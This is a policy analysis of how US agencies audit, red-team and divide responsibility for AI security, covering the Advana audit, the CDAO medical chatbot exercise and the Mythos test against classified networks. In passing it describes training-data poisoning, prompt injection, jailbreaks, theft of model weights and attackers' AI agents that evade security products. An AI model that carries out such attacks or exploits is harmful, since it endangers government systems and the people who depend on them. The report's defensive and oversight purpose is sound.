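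**Error notices.** Advana generated an error notice when a transfer failed, but only system owners who had signed up received it. The CDAO had put instructions in an online knowledge base but had not told the owners about them. At least one owner was not receiving the notices.

CDAO officials explained that they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to such a large and complicated system, and that they were short of staff and had high turnover. The auditors did not accept either reason as grounds for an exemption, because DOD's instruction allows no exceptions. But they suggested that if a control would cost too much, the CDAO could document that it was accepting the risk.

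### What an attacker could do with those gaps

The auditors were mainly worried that bad data would lead to bad decisions, for example about munitions and how long it takes to refill stocks. They did not look for attacks or check whether the data in Advana was correct. Senior leaders' staff could give them only limited examples of leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. The audit shows that required protections were missing, but not that anyone had tampered with the data or made a wrong decision because of it.

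An adversary could still use these gaps. An attacker with access to a forgotten privileged account could alter data on its way into Advana. An attacker who interrupted the depot's nightly file might leave planners working from last week's stock figures, without anyone at the depot being notified of the failure. If a component trained a model on the same records, either attack could poison the training data.

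If the CDAO introduced the missing validation checks, they would mostly catch accidents and clumsy tampering. A format check would reject a stock level entered as letters, but a careful attacker could still record 400 missiles where there are 40. Preventing plausible false records depends more on controlling who can write to the source system and who can change the connection, so the faults with accounts and agreements are probably more serious for security.

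### The CDAO's objections

The deputy under secretary of war for research and engineering, answering for the CDAO, rejected four of the 12 recommendations outright and agreed with at least seven. The auditors decided that five of the replies that agreed did not address the problem. The reply to one more recommendation is redacted in the public version. DoW OIG counted ten recommendations as unresolved. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the CDAO's office did not agree with ten, but the written replies show more agreement than that.

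Some of the objections have merit. The CDAO said that the access forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process. It also questioned whether 29 people controlled Advana's interfaces. Most connections are Python code that developers write in shared notebooks, and more than 10,000 users can manage them. In the CDAO's view, the NIST control was written with about a dozen administrators in mind. The auditors replied that they were concerned only with users authorised to perform security-relevant functions and had never asked for a review of all users.

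That exchange should worry a security specialist more than the faulty forms do, because if over 10,000 people can manage connections into Advana, correcting 26 forms protects only a small part of it. The CDAO said that number made individual review impractical, which may well be true. The CDAO would then need another way to notice a malicious change, such as automatic monitoring of the code.

The CDAO and the auditors also disagree about who is responsible for validating data. The CDAO argued that system owners are responsible and that Advana exists to give people flexible access to data. It is trying to reduce the number of agreements over two years and keep them only for unusual cases, in line with a DOD policy of sharing data as freely as possible among authorised users. The auditors answered that the NIST rules require an organisation to validate any data that enters its system, and that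 the CDAO remains responsible for Advana regardless of what its internal guidance requires.

The auditors have the stronger argument about what the rule requires. The existing agreements make the CDAO and the system owners jointly responsible for accurate transfers, but 78 systems had no agreement setting out even that shared responsibility. The CDAO thought validation was the owners' job, and some owners may never have known it was theirs. This is close to a control that nobody owned, a possibility the 2024 evaluation left open, although here the confusion was between the CDAO and dozens of system owners rather than between the CDAO and the CIO.

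MeriTalk reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered DOD to separate Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform, which is meant to support warfighting and intelligence missions. If the old connections move to the new platform unchanged, they will still lack the same agreements and checks, and errors there could matter more.

### The Energy Department's contractors

Disputes over authority also affect security at the Department of Energy, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons and relies on contractors to run most of its laboratories and production sites. On 22 December 2025, its inspector general published a report on the department's main management challenges, which warned that the department had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk.

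The AI part of the warning concerns governance. The inspector general wanted common standards that reflected how the department and its national laboratories develop and use AI, along with a catalogue and shared vocabulary for their data. A reliable catalogue would also help security by allowing the department to trace an AI system's training data.

Department directives require sites to follow the latest cybersecurity guidance, but some contractors were using outdated requirements to build and assess their defences. Officials told the inspector general that the requirements were often underfunded and that it was unclear how much authority the department's chief information officer had over individual sites. Sites resisted requirements they saw as unfunded and adopted local solutions.

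Outdated requirements matter more for AI than for most technology because many of the attacks are new. A contractor could pass an assessment based on old requirements without being asked about poisoned data or stolen weights. This is an inference, since MeriTalk's account does not link the problem to any weapons programme or AI system. It also does not state how many contractors or sites were involved. A report on management challenges draws largely on earlier audits and investigations, so it is better evidence of a persistent problem than of a newly discovered one.

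### The audits that Congress ordered

In section 6721 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, Congress required each inspector general responsible for an intelligence agency to audit that agency's use of AI by December 2024. They had to evaluate the agency's efforts to acquire and use AI for intelligence, including whether these followed guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations. The inspectors general also had to check compliance with the act's other provisions on emerging technology and identify barriers to "accelerated adoption".

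These questions address security only indirectly, through guidance that calls for AI to be secure as well as lawful and ethical. An inspector general could answer all three questions without attacking a model or checking who had access to its weights. The published results are mostly about adoption.

The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is one of the fuller public examples. Auditors measured the FBI and a small intelligence office in the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) against 15 provisions of the act. Ten could not be completed until ODNI acted. Of the other five, the DEA office had completed four and the FBI three. Neither had sent Congress a report on its AI work that was due in June 2023.

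Two of the ten stalled provisions concerned procedures for certifying IT systems and "authorization to operate", the formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. The delay meant that two agencies were waiting for a third before they could change how they approved systems. It does not mean that the FBI was running unapproved systems, because Congress's main aim in the act was to speed up adoption.

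FBI staff told auditors that companies may build AI into products without disclosing it. The bureau could find out from a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, but suppliers seldom provide one. FBI personnel might therefore use AI without knowing it and without review by the bureau's AI Ethics Council. An AI feature that an agency doesn't know about also goes without security testing, which was the danger with the chatbot that came unrequested in GSA's maintenance software.

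Another FBI official was concerned that suppliers are not required to have the accuracy of embedded AI independently tested. The bureau had partly addressed this by having NIST test some facial recognition products. Those tests measure accuracy, not resistance to attack.

The FBI was still finding out what AI it had. In March 2024 it asked its offices about systems that analyse images and video, and in August it asked about every other kind of AI. A third round in November was meant to fill in the details, and a complete inventory was expected that December. The FBI had also required AI projects to go before its ethics council once they moved beyond research. In October 2024 it published a policy on governing AI across the bureau, but the auditors could not fully assess it because the FBI finished it after their review.

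The DEA's intelligence office used a single AI tool, which another intelligence agency had built and vetted. The tool sorted and summarised foreign public reporting on drug-related topics. If it uses a language model, those reports could contain a prompt injection. The DEA office would depend on the other agency to have tested for such attacks, and the auditors did not report whether it had.

The auditors advised the DEA to look for more uses of AI. Each month the office reviewed thousands of investigative reports and produced about 800 intelligence products by hand, and the auditors thought AI could make this faster. The advice was sensible for the question Congress had asked, but each new tool would also need protecting. All five of the audit's recommendations were meant to improve compliance with the act, and DOJ OIG still listed four as open at the end of May 2025.

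The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, received the same kind of audit. The public result is one sentence in the NSA inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025. NSA's arrangements for governing AI were still evolving, and the inspector general found areas where the agency could strengthen governance and oversight of AI. The summary does not describe these areas or say how serious the problems were. NSA agreed with the recommendations, which are not public.

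### What classification hides

Some information about most of these classified reviews is public, but the amount varies greatly. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June memorandum announcing a check on earlier recommendations, lists two AI reports as classified. One, from August 2023, evaluated how defence intelligence agencies use "human language technology", a term that covers software for tasks such as transcription and translation. The memorandum gives only the report's title, number and date. Because the office was following up on open recommendations, some from that report had presumably been open for almost three years, but the memorandum does not show whether any concerned security.

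Slightly more is public about an older evaluation of AI at NSA, which the DOD and NSA inspectors general carried out together. In announcing it, DoD OIG said the purpose was to assess how NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, measured against DOD and intelligence community guidance. The web page for DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the report as classified but also points to a copy in the office's Freedom of Information Act reading room. The stated purpose suggests a review of how well NSA was adopting AI and following guidance, with security as at most one part of it.

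More is known about the second classified report in the June memorandum, the February 2026 evaluation of Maven at NGA, because NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a public summary. The inspectors general of DOD and NGA jointly assessed how effectively NGA had brought Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of DOD. They concluded that NGA had made significant progress and was following DOD policy. They also found that it had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop, standardise and maintain, and recommended that it write one.

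This finding is about governance, and the summary contains no finding about security. The evaluators may not have examined security, may have examined it and found nothing worth reporting, or may have found weaknesses and reported them only in the classified version. The first seems most likely because their stated objective did not mention security, but the summary does not confirm it.

The missing process could still affect security, because a maintenance plan determines who retrains an ageing model and who replaces a compromised one. Two organisations would be involved, since NGA took over Maven's imagery and mapping work in December 2022 while the CDAO took the rest.

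In September 2025, the inspector general of NGA, the agency that runs Maven, issued an alert about unauthorised software on the agency's networks. By the end of March 2026, NGA had worked out how the software got there and drawn up a plan to prevent a repeat. It had not yet satisfied the inspector general that it had either removed each program or assessed it for vulnerabilities and approved it. This is a gap in ordinary cybersecurity practice. The inspector general does not say how many programs were involved or whether any used AI.

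On the same date, the office had 14 reviews under way. One examined whether NGA's programme for managing supply-chain risks adequately protects its information systems. Another examined how the agency protects the research it pays universities and companies to do, which foreign governments try to steal. A third examined whether NGA ensures the integrity of geographic data from foreign partners. None of the three was specifically about AI, but all are relevant to attacks described earlier: compromising a supplier, stealing models and poisoning training data. The objectives of three other reviews were classified.

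Unclassified reports can also be redacted. DOD removed passages from the Advana audit because they contained "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts without classifying. These passages included the descriptions of all three systems that auditors examined closely. Readers can learn that one of the systems ran without an agreement for almost three years, but not what DOD uses it for, so they cannot judge how much harm false data from it might do.

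Inspectors general do not always get the access that the law gives them. The Intelligence Community's inspector general has authority across all 18 intelligence organisations and chairs a forum of the 12 inspectors general who oversee them, so it is a natural choice for investigating a weakness in an AI model that several agencies share. The law allows it direct access to any information it needs, however highly classified, but according to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), it has no technical means of reaching most records held outside ODNI.

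Investigators must request information from the agency concerned, and sometimes from the office they are investigating, which creates opportunities to conceal it. The inspector general's office reported substantive delays in obtaining information from agencies and other inspectors general between October 2025 and March 2026, and put the details in the classified version of its report.

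## What tests of AI systems and networks have shown

The auditors who examined Advana found privileged accounts whose paperwork had lapsed years earlier, but they did not try to get into the repository through one of them. An audit checks whether an agency has the required protections, which can produce a different result from testing whether a system withstands an attack.

Suppose a rule says that a named official must approve every change to a model's weights. An auditor looks for the approvals, while a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses, tries to make a change that nobody approved. An agency may have every approval on file and still fail the red team's test because its server accepts changes from anyone with an old password.

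A successful red-team attack proves that a system can be breached, but a failed one shows only that the team did not find a way in with the time and methods it had. Tests are also poor at explaining why a weakness exists. A red team can show that a tampered model would have gone into service, but it usually takes something like an audit to discover that two offices each thought the other was checking the model.

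The CDAO has had people look for faults in AI models. The NSA has used an AI model to test computer networks for faults. Public discussion often confuses these two kinds of test.

### Military medicine and three chatbots

The CDAO's exercise, part of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme, examined whether large language models were fit for use in military medicine. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025), the office worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to compare three well-known models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

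More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. The organisers asked them to act out realistic situations, such as summarising a patient's record or seeking clinical advice, using fictional cases. The volunteers reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

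That works out at about four findings per person, but it is hard to tell how often the models went wrong because the figures DOD released do not include the number of exchanges. The rate would be roughly one finding in every five exchanges if each volunteer had 20 exchanges with a model, and one in fifty if each had 200. DOD also did not say how many findings described the same fault, how many were serious or which of the three models did worst.

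It is hard to tell how much of this testing concerned security. The only kind of problem DOD described was demographic bias. A chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups of patients could harm them, but that is a fault of accuracy and fairness, since no adversary is involved. Many of the other "vulnerabilities" may have been similar. Clinicians can notice a dangerous recommendation that a computer specialist would miss, but they are less likely to know how a skilled attacker would manipulate the model. Nothing suggests that the CDAO asked them to attack the records systems or accounts that a working hospital chatbot would depend on.

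When asked which models it had used, DOD said the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from the volunteers, but a weaker one for withholding them afterwards, because a military hospital choosing a chatbot would presumably want to know which models were tested.

The follow-up to the exercise may turn out to be more useful than the exercise itself. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test questions for judging future products, and was writing a playbook so that other components could run their own exercises. GAO later found components struggling to learn from one another about governing AI. A playbook is an easy way to pass on a method, though it only helps components that know about it.

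### One exercise or continuous testing

Results from an exercise like this one go out of date whenever a supplier updates its model. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the CDAO to replace supplier-led pilots with a formal programme. Under the proposal, DOD would set safety thresholds when it buys a model, have red teams attack the model before deployment and run benchmarks throughout its life, keeping the benchmarks in a shared repository.

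The memo's proposal to combine benchmarks with red teams makes sense, although it contains no evidence that a particular military system is weak. Because a benchmark uses the same questions for every version of a model, an office can see whether an update made the model easier to manipulate. But suppliers can tune a model to do well on questions known in advance, and attackers have no reason to stick to those questions. Red teams can look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, although their results depend heavily on who is in the team and are harder to compare from year to year. They also require people who are in short supply, and a law now limits how far DOD can cut its red teams.

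Civilian government testers examine some of the same commercial models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, was testing Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. (The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October, when it issued joint advice with NSA (2026).) DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has since taken a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing companies' models.

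News that a test is under way does not show how the model performed. What the results can show also depends on what the testers were looking for. Anthropic had held Mythos back from public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A test of that ability would measure the danger the model poses to other systems, but not whether it resists prompt injection or whether a thief could copy its weights.

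### What Senator Warner said

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing about a test in which he said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Warner was speaking at a hearing of a different committee, on a different subject. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official hearing notice, lists four witnesses: one from a technology trade association, two from think tanks and one from AI Now, a research institute. Nobody from the NSA was there to confirm or correct him. He mentioned the test only briefly, while arguing that the government should require testing of the most advanced models before their release.

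*The Economist* then quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a report that the NSA had confirmed a breach, though no outsider had broken in. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced how the quotation lost its context. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said that reading the words literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He inferred, sensibly, that the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

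Joshi later said a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

On 23 June an official, also unnamed, gave the Associated Press a fuller account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together under Project Glasswing, through which the company gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official added that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

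### Finding a flaw and breaking in

Warner's version differs greatly from the official's. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let someone do something they should not be able to do. An intruder still has to make the flaw work on the real system, get past any other defences and reach something valuable. Finding many vulnerabilities quickly is therefore not the same as breaking into many systems, although the owners should certainly be worried.

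The accounts agree that an authorised test took place, that it used Mythos against sensitive government systems, and that it produced results within hours. They disagree on whether the model got into those systems. The phrase "almost all" comes only from Warner, who was repeating what someone else had told him.

Warner's position gives him access to classified briefings, so he is a much better source than most people who repeat the story, but the claim also helped his argument for compulsory testing. The government has an obvious interest in playing down weaknesses in its classified networks, and an anonymous official cannot easily be held responsible for an account that turns out to be wrong. Joshi and the Associated Press may also have heard from the same person, in which case there is only one denial. On present evidence, the narrower account is safer to rely on, because it fits everything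 the sources agree about and a misunderstanding between two people would be enough to explain the rest.

Several missing details would change how alarming the test was:

- **Starting point.** Agencies normally keep classified networks apart from the public internet. Testers who began with an account inside had already passed a barrier that a foreign attacker would have to cross.
- **Human help.** The officials did not say how much of the work experienced testers did, or what other tools they used.
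- **Version.** The NSA was using an early version, Mythos Preview, by April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April, and parts of the agency had the newer Mythos 5 by June. Neither official said which one the testers used.
- **Novelty.** The NSA may have known about some of the flaws already. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relayed reports that the agency had used Mythos to scan its own systems and to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, and was impressed by its speed. The officials behind those reports did not say what it had found or whether any of it was new.
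- **Comparison.** Nobody has published how long a good human team, or a different model, would have taken on the same systems.

Specialists disagree about the last of these. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising them but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security work, which gave them some basis for the comparison but also a reason to want the restrictions lifted. If they are right, some of the attention on Mythos should shift to the networks, since an adversary might find the same flaws with another model.

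### How the testers lost their tool

The restrictions also affected the NSA. In June the administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Some NSA analysts then learned they would lose access to Mythos, two unnamed people told Defense One. The official cited by Joshi said the agency's red teams had lost it too, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

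An order meant to keep a powerful model away from foreigners apparently also took it away from Americans who were using it to find holes in American networks, which looks like a coordination gap. The administration may have known this would happen and accepted it, but the public accounts don't show that it had planned a replacement. GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, lists a policy option for this kind of dependence: keeping a fallback, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for critical security work when an AI system becomes unavailable.

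Access had been uneven from the start. In April the NSA had Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, did not. An Anthropic official said, however, that the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Britain's intelligence agencies could access the model through the UK's AI Security Institute until the June order cut off the institute too. Two agencies running the same commercial software could therefore have had very different chances of finding a flaw in it that spring.

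### Why this matters for AI on the same networks

None of the public accounts mentions an AI system on the networks the testers examined. The test is still relevant to AI security because a model on a classified network is a file on a computer, and anyone who controls that computer also controls the model.

If one of the flaws let an intruder act as an administrator on a network hosting an image-recognition system like Maven, the intruder could copy the model's weights, replace the model with a tampered one, or alter the pictures used for the next round of training. They could also delete the logs that would have revealed the intrusion. Testing the model thoroughly against disguised launchers would not prevent any of this.

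Conversely, an agency could repair every flaw that Mythos found and still be running a model that was poisoned before it arrived. A scan of the network would not reveal the poisoning. Even on its most alarming reading, Warner's remark is evidence about the security of networks, not of the AI models running on them.

An AI tool that searches classified networks for weaknesses needs protection itself, because it produces a list of unrepaired flaws that a foreign intelligence service would value more than most documents on those networks.

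### What attackers have done with AI

The GAO assessment gives two examples from 2026 of what attackers have actually done, as opposed to what a red-team exercise shows they might be able to do.

In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into several devices, which had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. In June, investigators described a laboratory where attackers used AI agents to work on malicious software. The agents looked for new methods in published security research, tried them against various security products in test environments and reported which methods got past the products.

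GAO took both cases from industry reporting and did not investigate them itself. Security companies sell protection against such attacks and see mainly what happens to their own customers, so two cases cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are. GAO's summary does not identify the victims or suggest that either attacker reached a defence or intelligence agency.

Even so, the February case is instructive because the weaknesses were ordinary ones that any security manual covers. AI let an unskilled person test many more systems for them. An agency with forgotten accounts, as Advana seems to have had, is more exposed when an attacker can try old passwords with almost no effort. GAO's policy options include better use of fundamental cybersecurity practices, which is probably good advice.

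In the June case, the attackers in the laboratory had an advantage in speed because they could test their software against defences whenever they liked and keep whatever worked, whereas a defender's red team may visit a system once a year.

### How much a passed test is worth

GAO found that AI tools for cybersecurity are difficult to test, partly because all generative AI is nondeterministic, meaning that identical inputs can produce different outputs. The same model, unchanged, may refuse a malicious instruction one day and follow it the next.

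Suppose a planted instruction succeeds on average once in 50 attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After 50 tries, the chance of having missed the problem is still about 36 percent (0.98 to the 50th power), and it takes about 150 tries to reduce that to 5 percent.

If testers make 300 attempts and the model resists every one, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. But the same result is consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An office may therefore gain more from limiting how many attempts one account can make than from another week of testing.

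These calculations assume that the attacker uses the same method as the testers, but a real attacker may use a different one. The planners of a test decide which system to examine, where the red team starts, how long it has and what it must leave alone. Such limits help keep the red team from crashing a hospital's systems or a system that tracks missiles, but an adversary looks for whatever the planners left out. The additional AI testing environments GAO suggests would help somewhat, because a red team can attack a realistic copy much more aggressively than a system in use. To stay realistic, the copy must be updated whenever the original changes.

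Outsiders also depend on the agency that owns the system, which usually decides what to publish. DOD disclosed that it had over 800 findings but withheld almost all the detail. The NSA has released nothing about its work with Mythos, and what is known comes from a senator and anonymous officials. Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw is easy to justify, but it is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning, a year later, how many systems a red team attacked, how many it got into and how many of the flaws the agency has since repaired.

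## How AI security duties are divided between US agencies

Who must fix a flaw in a US government system depends mostly on whose system it is. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), CISA oversees the security of civilian agencies' systems. The secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) hold similar authority over sensitive defence and intelligence systems. Each agency head is also responsible for the national security systems the agency runs. Congress passed the act before agencies were using large language models, and the same divisions now apply to AI systems. CISA therefore oversees the security of a model on a civilian department's server, but not of an identical copy on a classified network.

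President Trump kept these boundaries in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told CISA to speed up the defence of civilian systems and the secretary of defense to do the same for DOD systems. He assigned national security systems to the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for them. Each had 30 days to act.

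The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and decide which patches should go out first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

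### Who can compel whom

| Office | Main duty in AI security | Systems covered | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Protects national security systems; decides which AI models have hacking abilities that call for extra scrutiny | National security systems in any agency; AI models, for the hacking assessment | Can issue directives on national security systems; cannot block a model's release |
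| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Advises on securing AI and works with companies | Mainly national security systems and defence contractors | None of its own |
| DOD's Chief Information Officer (CIO) | Sets policy on running and protecting information technology | DOD systems | Policy binds DOD components |
| CDAO | Sets policy on AI and data; offers shared services | DOD's uses of AI | Policy binds DOD components, which carry it out themselves |
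| DNI | Oversees the security of intelligence systems | The 18 intelligence organisations | Yes, but shared with the departments that house most of them |
| CISA | Oversees the defence of civilian federal systems | Civilian agencies; advice for infrastructure operators | Can issue directives to civilian agencies only |
| NIST's AI centre | Tests models and writes guidance | Commercial models, by agreement with their developers | None |

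The NSA director's authority comes from a second role, as "National Manager" for national security systems. Under National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, the National Manager can issue binding directives to any agency that runs such systems. The Super Intelligence Security Center, which was still called the AI Security Center in June 2026, belongs to the part of the NSA that works with industry. It has no comparable power, but its technical knowledge gives it influence. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, the centre provides most of the expertise for a task force on how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. An officer from Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, leads the task force.

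Within DOD, Cyber Command, rather than the CIO or the CDAO, runs the day-to-day defence of networks. It can order components to install a patch or disconnect a machine. The CIO and the CDAO write the policies that components follow the rest of the time, and DOD's inspector general found in 2024 that the two offices disagreed about which of them was responsible for what.

The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when DOD placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CIO still reports to the top of the department. The CDAO has lost some direct access but gained an influential official to argue its case. The move could help or hurt security. Michael's organisation includes people who understand how new technology fails, but its job is to get that technology into use, and an office under pressure to deliver a model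 quickly may be less inclined to delay it for another round of red-team testing.

NIST's centre depends on companies' consent. It is the government's main point of contact for the AI industry and has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The centre has no binding power, so publishing the results is one of the few ways it can influence other agencies. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerns reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models, a restriction that would limit this influence.

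### What is left of the October 2024 memorandum

Biden also signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Trump rescinded and replaced it, together with "associated guidance", on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so it no longer has any force as a presidential instruction. Some reference works, such as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, still describe it as enacted.

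Some arrangements from that period continue and do not depend on Biden's 2024 memorandum. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the predecessor of NIST's centre in August 2024, two months before the memorandum, and later renegotiated them. The NSA's centre also predates the memorandum, and Trump gave it new work in NSPM-11. The status of agencies' internal rules is less clear. Trump told agency heads to update their policies after the new guidance was issued, but he did not list the "associated guidance" he was cancelling. An internal rule written to carry out the 2024 memorandum might therefore stay in an agency's rulebook until the agency revises it.

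NSPM-11 is largely about adopting AI faster, but it contains several security tasks:

- The DNI, the secretary of defense and the NSA director were to write a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, in coordination with three other departments.
- The secretary of defense, acting through the NSA director, and the DNI were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
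- The same three officials and the secretary of energy were to form partnerships with willing companies, through the NSA's centre, to help protect the most advanced models from theft and other attacks.

All three were due by 3 October 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB, the White House budget office, were due to issue a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems a month earlier. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so some of the division of labour may be secret.

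NSPM-11 does not mention the CDAO or DOD's CIO. It assigns DOD's tasks to the secretary, who can delegate them to either office. This is normal in a presidential document, but it leaves DOD to decide how to divide responsibilities between the two offices, which they had already found difficult.

### The NSA's part in testing commercial models

Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials. Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create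 a compulsory licence.

A White House official said the voluntary AI testing framework was finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Only part of the system is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from assessing it, and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that companies could not see or contest the benchmark behind the label.

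According to DiMolfetta, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, though he did not name the companies taking part. Defense One (2026) later described the aim as access to a wide range of models. The order does not give the NSA the right to demand a model from a company.

The White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Yet in NSPM-11 Trump encouraged national security agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. An agency could therefore adopt an open-weight model that had never been through the programme, and would have to test the model itself or find another office to do it.

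Even for covered models, the tests measure how well a model can hack, not how secure it is. An NSA team with 30 days' access might well notice a backdoor or other flaw, but the order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention agencies already using an earlier version of the same model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the DNI, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

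Clayton is an unusual choice for White House AI czar. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. Under the U.S. Code, the DNI's core responsibility is to provide intelligence to the president, department heads, military commanders and Congress. Clayton's new influence over civilian matters comes from the president's backing, which a successor might not have.

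According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibilities. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. Members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

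Michael has the task most relevant to AI security, which is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports this task and the leaders' warning that they would not tolerate delayed notification. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Michael also oversees the CDAO, which could make it easier to get a company's warning to DOD's AI staff. Nobody has announced how the warning would reach a civilian department.

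Trump said the White House AI task force would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA already works with infrastructure operators and would be the obvious channel, but it has been missing from the public discussion of the task force. A second article four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with these operators without CISA.

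CISA has been absent from announcements but may still be involved in the work. Executive Order 14409 still gives it a part in the clearinghouse, the classified benchmark and the defence of civilian systems. On 20 October, five days after the task force adopted its charter, CISA and other agencies joined the NSA's centre and NIST's centre in publishing guidance on AI incidents.

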